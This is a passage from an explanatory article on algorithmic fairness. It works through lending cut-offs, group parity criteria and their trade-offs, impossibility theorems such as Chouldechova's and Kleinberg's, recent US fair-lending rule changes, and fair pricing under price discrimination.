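Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, derive the rule for a lender that cares only about profit. Let p be the probability that an applicant repays. A loan earns α if the borrower repays and loses β if the borrower defaults, and the same money would earn γ elsewhere. The loan is worth making when

pα − (1 − p)β > γ, or p > (β + γ)/(α + β).

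Only p, the probability of repayment, comes from a prediction, while the other numbers come from the lender's business. If a repaid loan earns 1, a default costs 9 and the money would otherwise earn nothing, the cut-off is 90%. If the money could earn 0.2 elsewhere, the cut-off rises to 92%. An employer's cut-off can be much lower. If interviewing a strong candidate is worth 4 and a wasted interview costs 1, the employer should interview anyone with more than a 20% chance of being strong. The budget often sets the cut-off for discounts. A phone company that can afford 500 discounts gives them to the 500 customers most likely to leave, so the cut-off changes with the budget.

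Suppose a lender with a 90% cut-off has two groups of 100 applicants. In group X, 50 people have a 95% chance of repaying and 50 have an 85% chance. In group Y, 20 have a 95% chance and 80 have an 85% chance. A loan at 95% earns 0.5 on average and a loan at 85% loses 0.5, so the lender approves 50 people in X and 20 in Y and expects to earn 35.

### Four rates to equalise

Write D = 1 for an approval, R = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and G for the group. The common parity criteria each require one of these rates to be the same in every group:

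- The selection rate, P(D = 1 | G), is the share of all applicants whom the lender approves. Equal selection rates also go by the names statistical parity and demographic parity.
- The true positive rate, P(D = 1 | R = 1, G), is the share of would-be repayers who get a loan. Researchers often call equality here "equal opportunity".
- The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | R = 0, G), is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan.
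- Precision, P(R = 1 | D = 1, G), is the share of approved applicants who repay.

Nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the true and false positive rates are estimates. On average, group X contains 90 people who would repay and 10 who would default, and group Y contains 87 and 13. The table shows each rate under the unconstrained plan, and the most profitable plan that equalises that rate across the two groups.

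| Rate to equalise | X and Y without a constraint | Approvals in X and Y with it | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50%, 20% | the same number in each, anywhere from 20 to 50 | 20 |
| True positive rate | 53%, 22% | about 21, 20 | 20.3 |
| False positive rate | 25%, 8% | 50, 35 | 27.5 |
| Precision | 95%, 95% | 50, 20 | 35 |

Under equal selection rates the lender earns 20 whether it approves 20 people in each group, 50, or any number in between, because each further approval in X earns 0.5 and the matching approval in Y loses 0.5. The cost of a default therefore determines whether 30 good applicants in X lose their loans or 30 more people in Y get one. If a default cost 8, the lender would do best by approving 50 in each group. If it cost 10, the lender would do best by approving 20 in each, which is levelling down, or reducing a gap by making the better-off worse off while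 nobody gains. A regulator who requires only equal selection rates lets the lender choose whichever outcome is more profitable.

Under equal true positive rates, the lender earns slightly more by cutting X to about 21 approvals than by keeping it at 50, which would require about 32 extra loans in Y and leave a profit of 19.2. Equal false positive rates help Y most, oddly by requiring the lender to approve more of Y's would-be defaulters. A quarter of those in X get loans, so a quarter of those in Y must too, and the lender can reach that number only by approving 15 people with an 85% chance of repaying. Equal precision changes nothing here, because everyone the lender approves in either group has a 95% chance of repaying. A bank could pass that test while approving X at two and a half times the rate of Y.

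### A separate cut-off for each group

In every row of the table, the lender ranks the applicants within each group by probability and approves those above a cut-off, which differs between groups. Moritz Hardt, Sam Corbett-Davies and their colleagues proved in 2016 and 2017 that the best plan takes this form under equal selection rates and equal true or false positive rates. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extend the result to partial fairness, to fairness scores based on how much each group benefits on average, and to principles other than equality, including maximin. They prove that every rule on the Pareto frontier, where neither profit nor fairness can improve without the other getting worse, applies a separate cut-off to each group.

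The proof works by swapping applicants. If a lender approves someone in Y at 85% and refuses someone in Y at 95%, approving the second instead of the first leaves Y's selection rate unchanged and raises profit by 1. A rule that allows such a swap is therefore not on the frontier, and a rule that allows none is a cut-off. The argument holds however the lender arrived at the rule. A modeller can alter the training data, penalise unfairness during training or adjust the decisions afterwards, but each method produces a rule for turning applicants into decisions, and no rule does better than the frontier.

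Wilms and Heitz tested this on US census records, using an existing algorithm by Liu and Vicente to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The algorithm trains a model for accuracy and fairness together, without using group membership as an input. When they chose a version with a gap of 5 percentage points in selection rates, the model had in effect lowered the cut-off for one group and raised it for the other, though the cut-offs were not sharp. Other fields in a record can act as proxies for group membership. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of salary, which can be a proxy for gender where men earn more. Wilms and Heitz call their finding anecdotal because it comes from one algorithm and one dataset, but their theorem gives a good reason to expect it elsewhere.

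The frontier is also useful to auditors, who can locate it using only the distribution of probabilities within each group. That distribution is much easier to estimate than each individual's probability. Discrimination cases can depend on whether a company could have met its goals with less inequality, and the company's distance from the frontier is an upper limit on how much better it could have done. However, the theorem covers one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't apply to a rule that must equalise true and false positive rates together.

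### When the best plan refuses the strongest candidates

Some plans on the frontier use a maximum cut-off for one group, selecting the people below it and excluding those in the group who are most likely to succeed.

In Wilms and Heitz's example, a medical treatment is worth +1 to a patient who has the disease and −1 to one who doesn't, because of side effects. The clinic gains 1 from treating an ill patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so without a fairness constraint it would treat anyone at least 33% likely to be ill. The fairness score is the gap between the two groups' average benefit, and smaller is better. One sensible way to narrow the gap is to raise the cut-off for the group that benefits less. This makes that group better off, because on average the treatment harms anyone less than 50% likely to be ill. The clinic can also narrow the gap by reducing the other group's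 benefit, and at first it loses least by treating people in that group who are probably healthy. By the time the gap is down to 0.18, the worse-off group has a cut-off of 42%, and everyone in the better-off group gets the treatment.

To shrink the gap further, the clinic has to withhold treatment from people in the better-off group, starting with those most certain to be ill. Refusing a patient who is certainly ill adds 1 to the clinic's loss and removes one unit of benefit, while refusing patients who are 60% likely to be ill adds 2 for every unit removed. Hardly anyone would call the resulting plan fair. The problem arises because the gap is the only measure of fairness being scored. A clinic that scored plans by the average benefit of the worse-off group would raise that group's cut-off and leave the other group alone, because harming the better-off adds nothing to that score. Requiring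 equal selection rates does not cause this problem either, since it counts every approval as the same benefit whoever receives it.

Requiring equal precision across groups can lead a decision-maker to select the people least likely to succeed first. Many organisations track precision, the share of selected people who turn out as hoped. Police forces call it the hit rate, and the online advertising equivalent is the click-through rate. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, study a bank that gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so it breaks even on applicants with a 30% chance of repaying. At any fixed precision above 30%, the bank earns the same average profit per approval, so it wants to approve as many people as possible. If a group's average chance of repaying is above the target precision, the bank can approve the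 most people by starting with those least likely to repay and working upwards until the average among those approved reaches the target.

In a small case with the same gains and losses, a large group has 60 applicants who are 90% likely to repay and 180 who are 50% likely, an average of 60%. A small group has 12 of each, an average of 70%. Without a constraint, the bank approves all 264 and earns 816. To equalise precision at 70%, it would have to refuse 120 of the large group's weaker applicants, and its profit would fall to 576. To equalise at 60%, it can approve everyone in the large group, all 12 of the small group's weaker applicants and only 4 of its stronger ones, and earn 768. A bank that maximises profit therefore refuses eight people who are 90% likely to repay, while lending to everyone in their group who is 50% likely. Baumann and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated population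 where one group was a tenth the size of the other. They also prove that if the bank must equalise the repayment rate among the people it refuses as well as among those it approves, then in every group but one, some people lose out to weaker candidates from their own group.

A decision-maker can satisfy a parity constraint by selecting people who are likely to fail. In *Cherry on the Cake*, Favier and Calders (2024) call this cherry-picking, a term that researchers had mostly kept for people acting in bad faith. They describe a college that admits men more leniently than women, so its precision (the share of admitted students who succeed) is lower for men. The college doesn't want to turn men away, and its overworked staff don't want many more students. So it admits a few women who will almost certainly drop out, which lowers the women's precision to the men's and lets the college show that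 it has complied. Favier and Calders prove that, for a wide range of parity constraints, an optimiser can produce such a plan even when nobody acts in bad faith.

A parity audit doesn't help the eight strong applicants, because the bank passes it by refusing them. The bank also couldn't give them a reason they would accept, since the reason is that their group was too likely to repay. An X applicant at 85% who is refused while a Y applicant at 85% gets a loan has a different complaint. Favier and Calders think a difference between groups can be justified, for instance because past discrimination has skewed the data, but that argument doesn't apply to two people in the same group. The loans may not benefit the people who get them either. Half of the small group's weaker borrowers will default, and Favier and Calders warn that such defaults can seem to confirm a prejudice about the whole group.

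The bank could add a second constraint that it never approves anyone less likely to repay than someone it refuses from the same group. Here, that would bring back the plan that earns 576, and 120 people in the large group would lose their loans so that eight in the small one could keep theirs. Dropping equal precision as the target looks better than either plan. Equal selection rates and equal true positive rates never lead a profit-maximising lender to refuse someone and approve a less likely repayer from the same group.

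### Correcting predictions or correcting decisions

Scantamburlo and colleagues also treat fairness as a property of decisions, and they call the phrase "fair predictions" misleading. The loan example supports this view. With a cut-off of 90%, the lender approves 50 people in X and 20 in Y. If it lowers the cut-off to 80% and keeps the same predictions, it approves everyone in both groups, so the selection rates are equal. Whether the lender meets the criterion therefore depends on the cut-off as well as the model.

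They also argue that the modeller should deliver probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. Every applicant in the example is more likely to repay than to default, so a model that returned only the more likely outcome would label all 200 as repayers. A lender that acted on those labels would lose 30.

They use this to divide responsibilities between the decision-maker and the modeller. The decision-maker chooses the outcome to predict, the groups to compare, the fairness criterion and how much profit to give up for it, because these choices require knowledge of the business and its social setting that a modeller rarely has. The modeller has to supply the probabilities and a measure of their accuracy. If the decision-maker wants group parity, the modeller must also calibrate the probabilities for each group, so that about 85% of the people in it with a score of 85% repay. The modeller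 must then supply the distribution of probabilities in each group, such as 50 and 50 in X and 20 and 80 in Y, which was needed to work out the table above. The decision-maker remains responsible for a fair outcome, but a bank can't meet that responsibility if it buys a scoring model without this information. If the modeller builds fairness into the training instead, the decision-maker has to announce the decision rule beforehand and stick to it.

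The division of labour works less well when the probabilities are wrong for one group. Suppose that 30 of the 80 people in Y with a score of 85% really have a 95% chance of repaying, and that the model underrates them because it learned mostly from people in X. With correct probabilities, the lender would approve 50 people in each group without any constraint and earn 50. With the wrong probabilities, a lender required to approve 50% of each group would pick 30 of the 80 by lot and earn about 31. The selection rates are equal in both cases, but under the lottery only about 11 of the 30 underrated applicants get a loan. Poor estimates therefore need better data or calibration, while changing the decision rule makes more sense when the estimates are sound but their consequences are unacceptable.

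De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, change the model only in the range of scores that could affect a decision. If a phone company makes offers only to customers with scores above 0.7, matching men's and women's scores around 0.2 gains it nothing and makes the scores less accurate.

They trained neural networks to minimise a weighted sum of prediction error and an unfairness penalty, which measured how far one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's. The global version of the penalty compared all the scores, while the decision-centric version compared only the highest scores in each group, taking the same percentage that an unpenalised model placed above the cut-off. They tried 20 penalty weights, from 0 to 0.95. They used three datasets: 7,032 telecom customers, 44,942 customers in a private dataset on which customers leave, and 32,561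 of the census records that Wilms and Heitz also used. The groups in all three were men and women.

To control the amount of bias, they altered the telecom data. Among customers of one sex who had stayed with the company, they relabelled as leavers the quarter, half or three quarters with the highest predicted chance of leaving. Without a penalty, the gap between the sexes, measured as the area between their cumulative score curves above a cut-off of 0.7, was 0.06, 0.12 and 0.19 at the three levels of bias. The gap was only 0.01 in the private data and 0.02 in the census records.

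At the lowest level of bias, the two penalties did about equally well. At higher levels, the decision-centric penalty gave better predictions for the same gap, and its lead grew as the cut-off rose from 0.5 to 0.8, leaving fewer people above it. On both customer datasets, the penalty could close much of the gap with little loss of accuracy, but on the census records even a small penalty hurt accuracy. A few penalised models were both fairer and more accurate than the unpenalised one, probably because the penalty kept them from fitting noise in the training data.

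The design somewhat favours the new method because, as De Vos and colleagues acknowledge, the decision-centric penalty minimises a quantity close to the fairness measure. They also relabelled the customers before setting aside the test data, so the test labels contain the bias they planted, and a model that undoes it can appear less accurate. The comparison between the two penalties still holds because both were tested in the same way, but the losses on the telecom data are a poor guide to how much a real company would lose by making its model fairer.

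A firm that decides in batches doesn't need to build fairness into its model's training. A lender that has all 200 applications at once can set a separate cut-off for each group and get exactly equal selection rates. De Vos and colleagues designed their method for decisions that arrive one at a time while the budget changes, and they say separate cut-offs are not possible there. That seems too strong, because a firm that knows the distribution of scores in each group can look up a new pair of cut-offs whenever its budget changes. A better reason to build fairness into the training is that the law may forbid a lender from looking at group membership when it decides.

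### Group membership and the law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants because of race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. Setting a 90% cut-off for one race and an 84% cut-off for another clearly appears to be such discrimination. For decades regulators also read the act as covering disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule falls more heavily on one group without a legitimate reason. Lenders therefore had a legal reason to narrow gaps between groups, but using a different cut-off for each group, the most direct way to do so, risked breaking the same law.

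In 2026 the US federal government removed much of the pressure to narrow gaps between groups. Under a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the act no longer supports disparate-impact claims. For-profit lenders also may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define special purpose credit programmes, which serve people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Those programmes had been a lawful way to take group membership into account. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims too, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

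The CFPB rule took effect on 21 July, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but has never ruled on them under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to challenge the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports a second suit. States can still adopt their own disparate-impact rules. New Jersey did, and mortgage lenders sued over it in September, arguing that the state is pushing them towards race-conscious choices that federal law bars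 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Wilms and Heitz's census test makes this harder to resolve. If separate cut-offs are discriminatory, a court would also have to decide whether a model that never receives group membership but arrives at nearly the same cut-offs is lawful. It is difficult to see why only one should be lawful when most applicants would get the same answer from both. A ban that covers only the use of group membership as an input would mainly help lenders whose models are hard to inspect.

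## Why fairness criteria conflict

Equal error rates and equal precision across groups both sound fair, and many people would ask for both. Usually no decision-maker, whether an algorithm or a judge, can provide both. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic, but researchers disagree a good deal about how to respond to the result.

The modern results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those with no new arrest in the next two years, black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk, according to *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021). Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's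 race. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey by a researcher who had analysed the dispute, notes that the two sides agreed about the data but disagreed about how to measure bias. Researchers studying school and employment tests had run into similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) points out.

### Four rates tied together

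Suppose a tool flags some members of a group as likely to reoffend. Let p be the group's base rate, the share of its members who will reoffend. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

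Correct flags make up p × TPR of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so wrong flags make up p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV of the group. Non-reoffenders make up 1 − p of it, and dividing the wrong flags by that number gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived her impossibility result from this formula. If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they can't also have both the same TPR and the same FPR. She assumes only that the tool sorts people into high and low risk and that they later reoffend or don't.

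Suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and the tool's PPV and TPR are both 80% in each group. In the first group, the tool flags 40 of the 50 reoffenders and 10 of the 50 non-reoffenders, so its FPR is 20%. In the second, it flags 16 of the 20 reoffenders and 4 of the 80 non-reoffenders, so its FPR is 5%. Non-reoffenders in the first group are therefore four times as likely to be flagged, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders. The table shows what happens when the court equalises a different pair of rates.

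| Rates kept equal | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% | Rate that differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and TPR | 40 right flags, 10 wrong | 16 right, 4 wrong | FPR: 20% and 5% |
| PPV and FPR | 10 right, 2.5 wrong | 16 right, 4 wrong | TPR: 20% and 80% |
| TPR and FPR | 40 right, 10 wrong | 16 right, 16 wrong | PPV: 80% and 50% |

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and true positive rate were the same for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The measured ratio was higher because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova calculates that matching the white false positive rate while keeping the positive predictive value equal would mean failing to flag about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend.

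### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a score between 0 and 1. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who will have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
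- Balance for the negative class: people who won't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. This holds even if the tool has the true probability of the outcome for every combination of characteristics it can observe and may assign scores partly at random.

Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who will have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people who won't have the outcome and y the average of those who will. Balance makes x and y the same for both groups, so for each base rate p,

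(1 − p)x + py = p.

Suppose a risk score is calibrated in two groups, so that each group's average score equals its base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. Suppose also that people without the outcome have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that people with the outcome have the same average score, y, in both groups. A base rate of 50% then requires x + y = 1, and a base rate of 20% requires 4x + y = 1. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions, including giving everyone a score equal to the base rate.

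COMPAS meets neither exception. By Northpointe's own analysis, a randomly chosen reoffender outscored a randomly chosen non-reoffender only about 70% of the time. Kleinberg and his colleagues also proved that any tool that nearly meets all three conditions must be close to one of the exceptions.

Under Chouldechova's formula, groups with different base rates can have equal PPV and equal error rates without perfect prediction. If PPV is 100%, the FPR is zero in both groups, even if the tool misses half the reoffenders in each. Calibration rules this out because it also requires people labelled low-risk to reoffend at the same rate in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 20%, a third of the unflagged people in the first group would reoffend, but only a ninth in the second.

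Equal selection rates also conflict with other fairness criteria. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, a tool can combine equal selection rates with equal TPR and FPR only if its predictions are worthless. The selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the base rate. If two groups have base rates of 50% and 20% but the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates match only if TPR equals FPR, so the tool flags reoffenders no more often than anyone else. Equal selection rates and equal PPV can go together, for instance if the tool flags 20 of the 100 people in each group and is right about 16 of them. But then 34 of the 80 unflagged people in the first group reoffend, compared with 4 of the 80 in the second.

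These conflicts arise in allocating resources as well as in making predictions. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that notions of fairness based on people's utilities can be incompatible when they measure those utilities against different baselines. In the storm example, reconnecting 600 homes in each district is equal by number of homes, but it gives A 18% of the most it could have had, B 27% and C 55%.

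### What equal base rates would not settle

Fairness criteria can conflict even when base rates are equal. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 50%. In group J, half the people have a 10% chance of reoffending and half have a 90% chance. In group K, the tool's predictions are less informative, and it gives half the people a 40% chance and half a 60% chance. A court that flags everyone with a chance above 50% flags half of each group, but the false positive rate is 10% in J and 40% in K.

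This gap is mathematically avoidable, because the tool could meet all three of Kleinberg's conditions by making J's scores as imprecise as K's. That would make predictions worse for J and no better for K, which is a kind of levelling down. The survey cites work by Pleiss and colleagues showing that reconciling compatible criteria can require this kind of sacrifice.

People disagree on principle about whether K's 40% is unfair. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that it isn't, because the tool used the best available evidence and ignored group membership. On this view, only calibration matters for fairness. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro has said that the group with more errors bears the burden of the algorithm's uncertainty. This complaint seems strongest when the court could easily reduce the uncertainty, say by collecting better information about people in K, and much weaker when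 nobody knows how to predict their behaviour better.

Unequal base rates can also result partly from measurement. Chouldechova warns that the Broward data record arrests, and that police solve only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If they catch offenders in one group more often, the recorded base rates will differ by more or less than the true ones. The arithmetic holds for whichever outcome the court uses, but the court can replace a badly measured outcome with a different one.

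A modeller cannot create equal base rates by editing the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual measures then indicated parity, but when the researchers used data from audit studies, they still found an absolute disparity of about 10%.

### Accepting small gaps

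Few decision-makers need rates to match exactly, so Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the theorems matter less in practice than people think. If PPV, TPR and FPR may each differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points, they find many combinations of rates that meet this standard when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20.

If two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, and PPV and TPR are 80% in both, the formula gives FPRs of 20% and 13.3%. Changing PPV to 82% in the first group and 78% in the second brings the FPRs to 17.6% and 15.0%, so no gap is larger than 4 points. With base rates of 50% and 20%, gaps of 5 points in both PPV and TPR still leave the FPRs more than 10 points apart. If PPV is about 90% instead, the same gaps bring the FPRs within 5 points of each other. This fits Bell and colleagues' finding that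 more precise tools have more room to satisfy all the criteria approximately.

Bell and colleagues also tested the idea on five real datasets, covering school exams, loans, diabetes and US census records. For each of 32 combinations of dataset, outcome and grouping, they searched for a set of people to select that met all three criteria within a small margin, with 30% of the selections wrong. They found one for 29 of the 32. The exceptions included a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. But the search used the true outcomes to choose whom to select, so it proves that a suitable selection exists, not that a model could find it without knowing the outcomes. They leave that problem open.

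A margin in percentage points can also hide a large relative difference. If PPV and TPR are 80% in both groups, base rates of 20% and 5% give FPRs of 5% and about 1%. The gap of about 4 points passes a 5-point test, although non-reoffenders in one group are falsely flagged almost five times as often as in the other. ProPublica's complaint was about this kind of ratio, so passing such a test doesn't resolve it.

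*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) uses relaxation experiments like these to argue that impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice. Smola and Smola give a more exact answer for one pair of criteria. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between TPR and FPR in either group. With a base-rate gap of 30 points and a tool whose TPR is 80% and FPR is 20%, the minimum is 18 points. With the 12-point gap in Broward County and a weaker tool, whose TPR is 30 points above its FPR, the minimum is only 3.6 points, which many courts could accept. So the conflict can be mild, but that may only be because the tool doesn't predict much.

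They then computed the best achievable trade-offs on COMPAS and two sets of income data, splitting each dataset ten ways. In all 30 cases, making the error rates exactly equal reduced accuracy only for the group that was easier to predict, much as in the example of J and K.

Relaxing the criteria therefore often makes a compromise possible, but people still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable and whether to measure it as a difference or a ratio.

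Passing hard cases to a human doesn't remove the conflict either. A tool could decide only a subset of cases where the two groups have equal base rates, and meet every criterion on those cases. But the survey points out that the whole process, including the human decisions, is still subject to the theorems.

### Choosing by who bears the error

If the criteria can't all hold, a decision-maker can ask which mistake does the most harm, and to whom. Chouldechova models a court that gives flagged defendants the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. Among non-reoffenders, the gap between the groups' average penalties equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the longest and shortest penalties. If those penalties are twelve months and zero, and the false positive rates are 20% and 5%, non-reoffenders serve an average of 2.4 months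 in one group and 0.6 in the other.

This is a good reason to care about FPR when a flag leads to punishment. When a flag leads to help, the worse mistake is usually to miss someone who needs it. Bell and colleagues give the example of a school that uses predictions to offer tutoring, where the fairness question is whether the school misses struggling pupils more often in one group than in another.

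Chouldechova suggests that, at least in some cases, the best approach is to equalise the error rates and let PPV differ. The bottom row of the table shows how this can do harm. Compared with the top row, nothing changes for the group with the 50% base rate, while 12 more non-reoffenders in the other group get a high-risk label. This equalises the FPRs, but nobody benefits except perhaps a court that wanted to pass an audit. Raising the cut-off for the group with the 50% base rate would spare some of its non-reoffenders a high-risk label, but the court would also miss more of that group's reoffenders, and some of their victims would probably belong to the same group.

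People who focus on errors also disagree with one another. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman thinks calibration concerns what to believe, while fairness concerns what to do. She compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, since a difference suggests the decision-maker weighs the two mistakes differently depending on who suffers them. In the top row of the table, the tool makes 10 mistakes of each kind in one group and 4 of each kind in the other. The ratio is 1 in both groups, so the tool passes her test. But its FPRs are 20% and 5%, which is a heavier burden on one group in Chouldechova's model.

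### One cut-off for everyone

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same cut-off for acceptable risk to everyone, instead of using parity as the test. They argue that a well-chosen cut-off maximises a natural measure of welfare for every group.

Their main objection to error rates is that the rates depend on people far from the cut-off. Suppose a court flags everyone with more than a 50% risk of reoffending, and a group has 50 people at 10% and 50 at 60%. On average, the court flags 20 of the 65 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate (FPR) of 31%. If the police arrest 50 more people with a 10% risk, the FPR falls to 18%. It would be odd to call the system fairer when the only change is that more low-risk people are under arrest.

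Calibration does not guarantee fairness. A bank could score applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. The scores could be perfectly calibrated, and the bank could still use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in poorer areas. Ignoring group membership does not guarantee fairness either. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores sex overestimates their risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have adopted separate tools for women and men for that reason.

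A single cut-off is an attractive rule when the risk estimates are good and a mistake does about the same harm whoever suffers it. Neither condition always holds. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that data on arrests for minor crimes can exaggerate the risk posed by black defendants, and suggest predicting arrests for violent offences instead, which they think suffer less from this bias. They also accept that a bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups. For someone who gives priority to the worse-off, a loan counts for more when a poorer applicant gets it, so a single cut-off on the probability of repayment no longer maximises welfare. Choosing a welfare function instead of a parity criterion makes the value judgement easier to see, but it does not close the gap in false positives between groups.

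### Changing what the decision does

Green proposes changing the circumstances that make the conflict matter. He points out that even a perfect risk tool, which would satisfy both ProPublica's criterion and Northpointe's, would lead courts to detain a larger share of black defendants than of white defendants, in effect punishing them for conditions that discrimination helped to create. If that is unjust, choosing the right parity criterion can't fully remedy it.

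Green proposes reforms before and after the decision. Better access to education, welfare and affordable housing can reduce crime beforehand, and so narrow the gap in base rates. Afterwards, courts can detain fewer people and offer support to high-risk defendants. He says several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, without any observed increase in reoffending.

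In Chouldechova's model, closing the gap in base rates makes it possible to equalise FPR, TPR and PPV together. Shortening the penalty leaves the FPRs unchanged but reduces the harm. If the longest penalty falls from twelve months to two, the gap between the groups' average penalties for non-reoffenders drops from 1.8 months to 0.3, or about nine days.

Green calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness, which is too strong if it means that the theorems no longer apply. As long as base rates differ, a support programme that selects people by predicted risk will have unequal error rates or unequal precision. Unequal access to help is usually easier to accept than unequal detention, but if places are scarce, it may still matter a great deal to the people left out. Reforms to schools and housing also take years, and a judge with a violent defendant in court needs a rule now.

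Green concedes much of this. He says that his approach doesn't end conflicts between values, that its opponents will fight it politically, and that many worthwhile reforms won't be achievable soon. He also still sees a use for ordinary parity criteria where neither the disparities in the data nor the consequences of the decision reinforce social hierarchies. Decision-makers therefore still have to choose among the criteria in those cases, and in practice so does every court or bank that has to decide before the reforms arrive.

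## Fair prices

Fairness rules are easier to test in pricing than in any other business decision. A shop knows what it charged, who bought and what it earned, whereas a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Economists have standard measures of what customers gain from a price, so they can work out how a fairness rule affects both the customers and the seller.

In *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei consider a seller with one product and two groups of customers. Each customer has a valuation, the most they would pay, and buys if the price is no higher. The seller knows how valuations vary within each group but not any one person's valuation, so it sets one price per group. A buyer's consumer surplus is their valuation minus the price, and anyone who doesn't buy has a surplus of zero. Total welfare is the seller's profit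 plus all the customers' surplus.

They propose four definitions of fair prices:

- Price fairness: both groups pay the same price.
- Demand fairness: the same share of each group buys.
- Surplus fairness: the average surplus per person is the same in both groups.
- No-purchase valuation fairness: the people who don't buy have the same average valuation in both groups.

Price fairness underlies most anti-discrimination law. Demand fairness suits a college that wants students from every background to have the same chance of enrolling. The last definition concerns how much people lose when they are priced out. Cohen and colleagues link it to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which has said it is more concerned when a pricing practice severely harms a small, vulnerable group.

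### Separate prices or one price

Suppose the two groups are the same size and an extra unit costs the seller nothing. Valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in the richer group and from 0 to 60 in the poorer one. The totals below are for one average customer from each group.

At a price p, the share of the richer group that buys is 1 − p/100, so the seller earns p(1 − p/100) per person in the group. This is highest at a price of 50, when half the group buys and the seller earns 25. The same reasoning gives a price of 30 for the poorer group, where half buy and the seller earns 15, for a total profit of 40. Buyers in the richer group value the product at 75 on average and pay 50, a surplus of 25 for half the group, or 12.5 per person. Buyers in the poorer group value it at 45 on average and pay 30, a surplus of 15 for half the group, or 7.5 per person. Total welfare is 40 + 12.5 + 7.5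 = 60.

If the seller has to charge everyone the same, its profit is

p(1 − p/100) + p(1 − p/60) = 2p − 2p²/75,

which is highest at a price of 37.5. Profit falls to 37.5. In the richer group 62.5% now buy, with an average surplus of 31.25 per buyer, or 19.5 per person. In the poorer group 37.5% buy, with an average surplus of 11.25 per buyer, or 4.2 per person. Total welfare rises to 61.25.

| Rule | Prices (richer, poorer) | Share buying | Surplus per person | Average valuation of non-buyers | Profit | Total welfare |
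|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 30 | 50%, 50% | 12.5, 7.5 | 25, 15 | 40 | 60 |
| Equal prices | 37.5, 37.5 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 19.5, 4.2 | 18.75, 18.75 | 37.5 | 61.25 |
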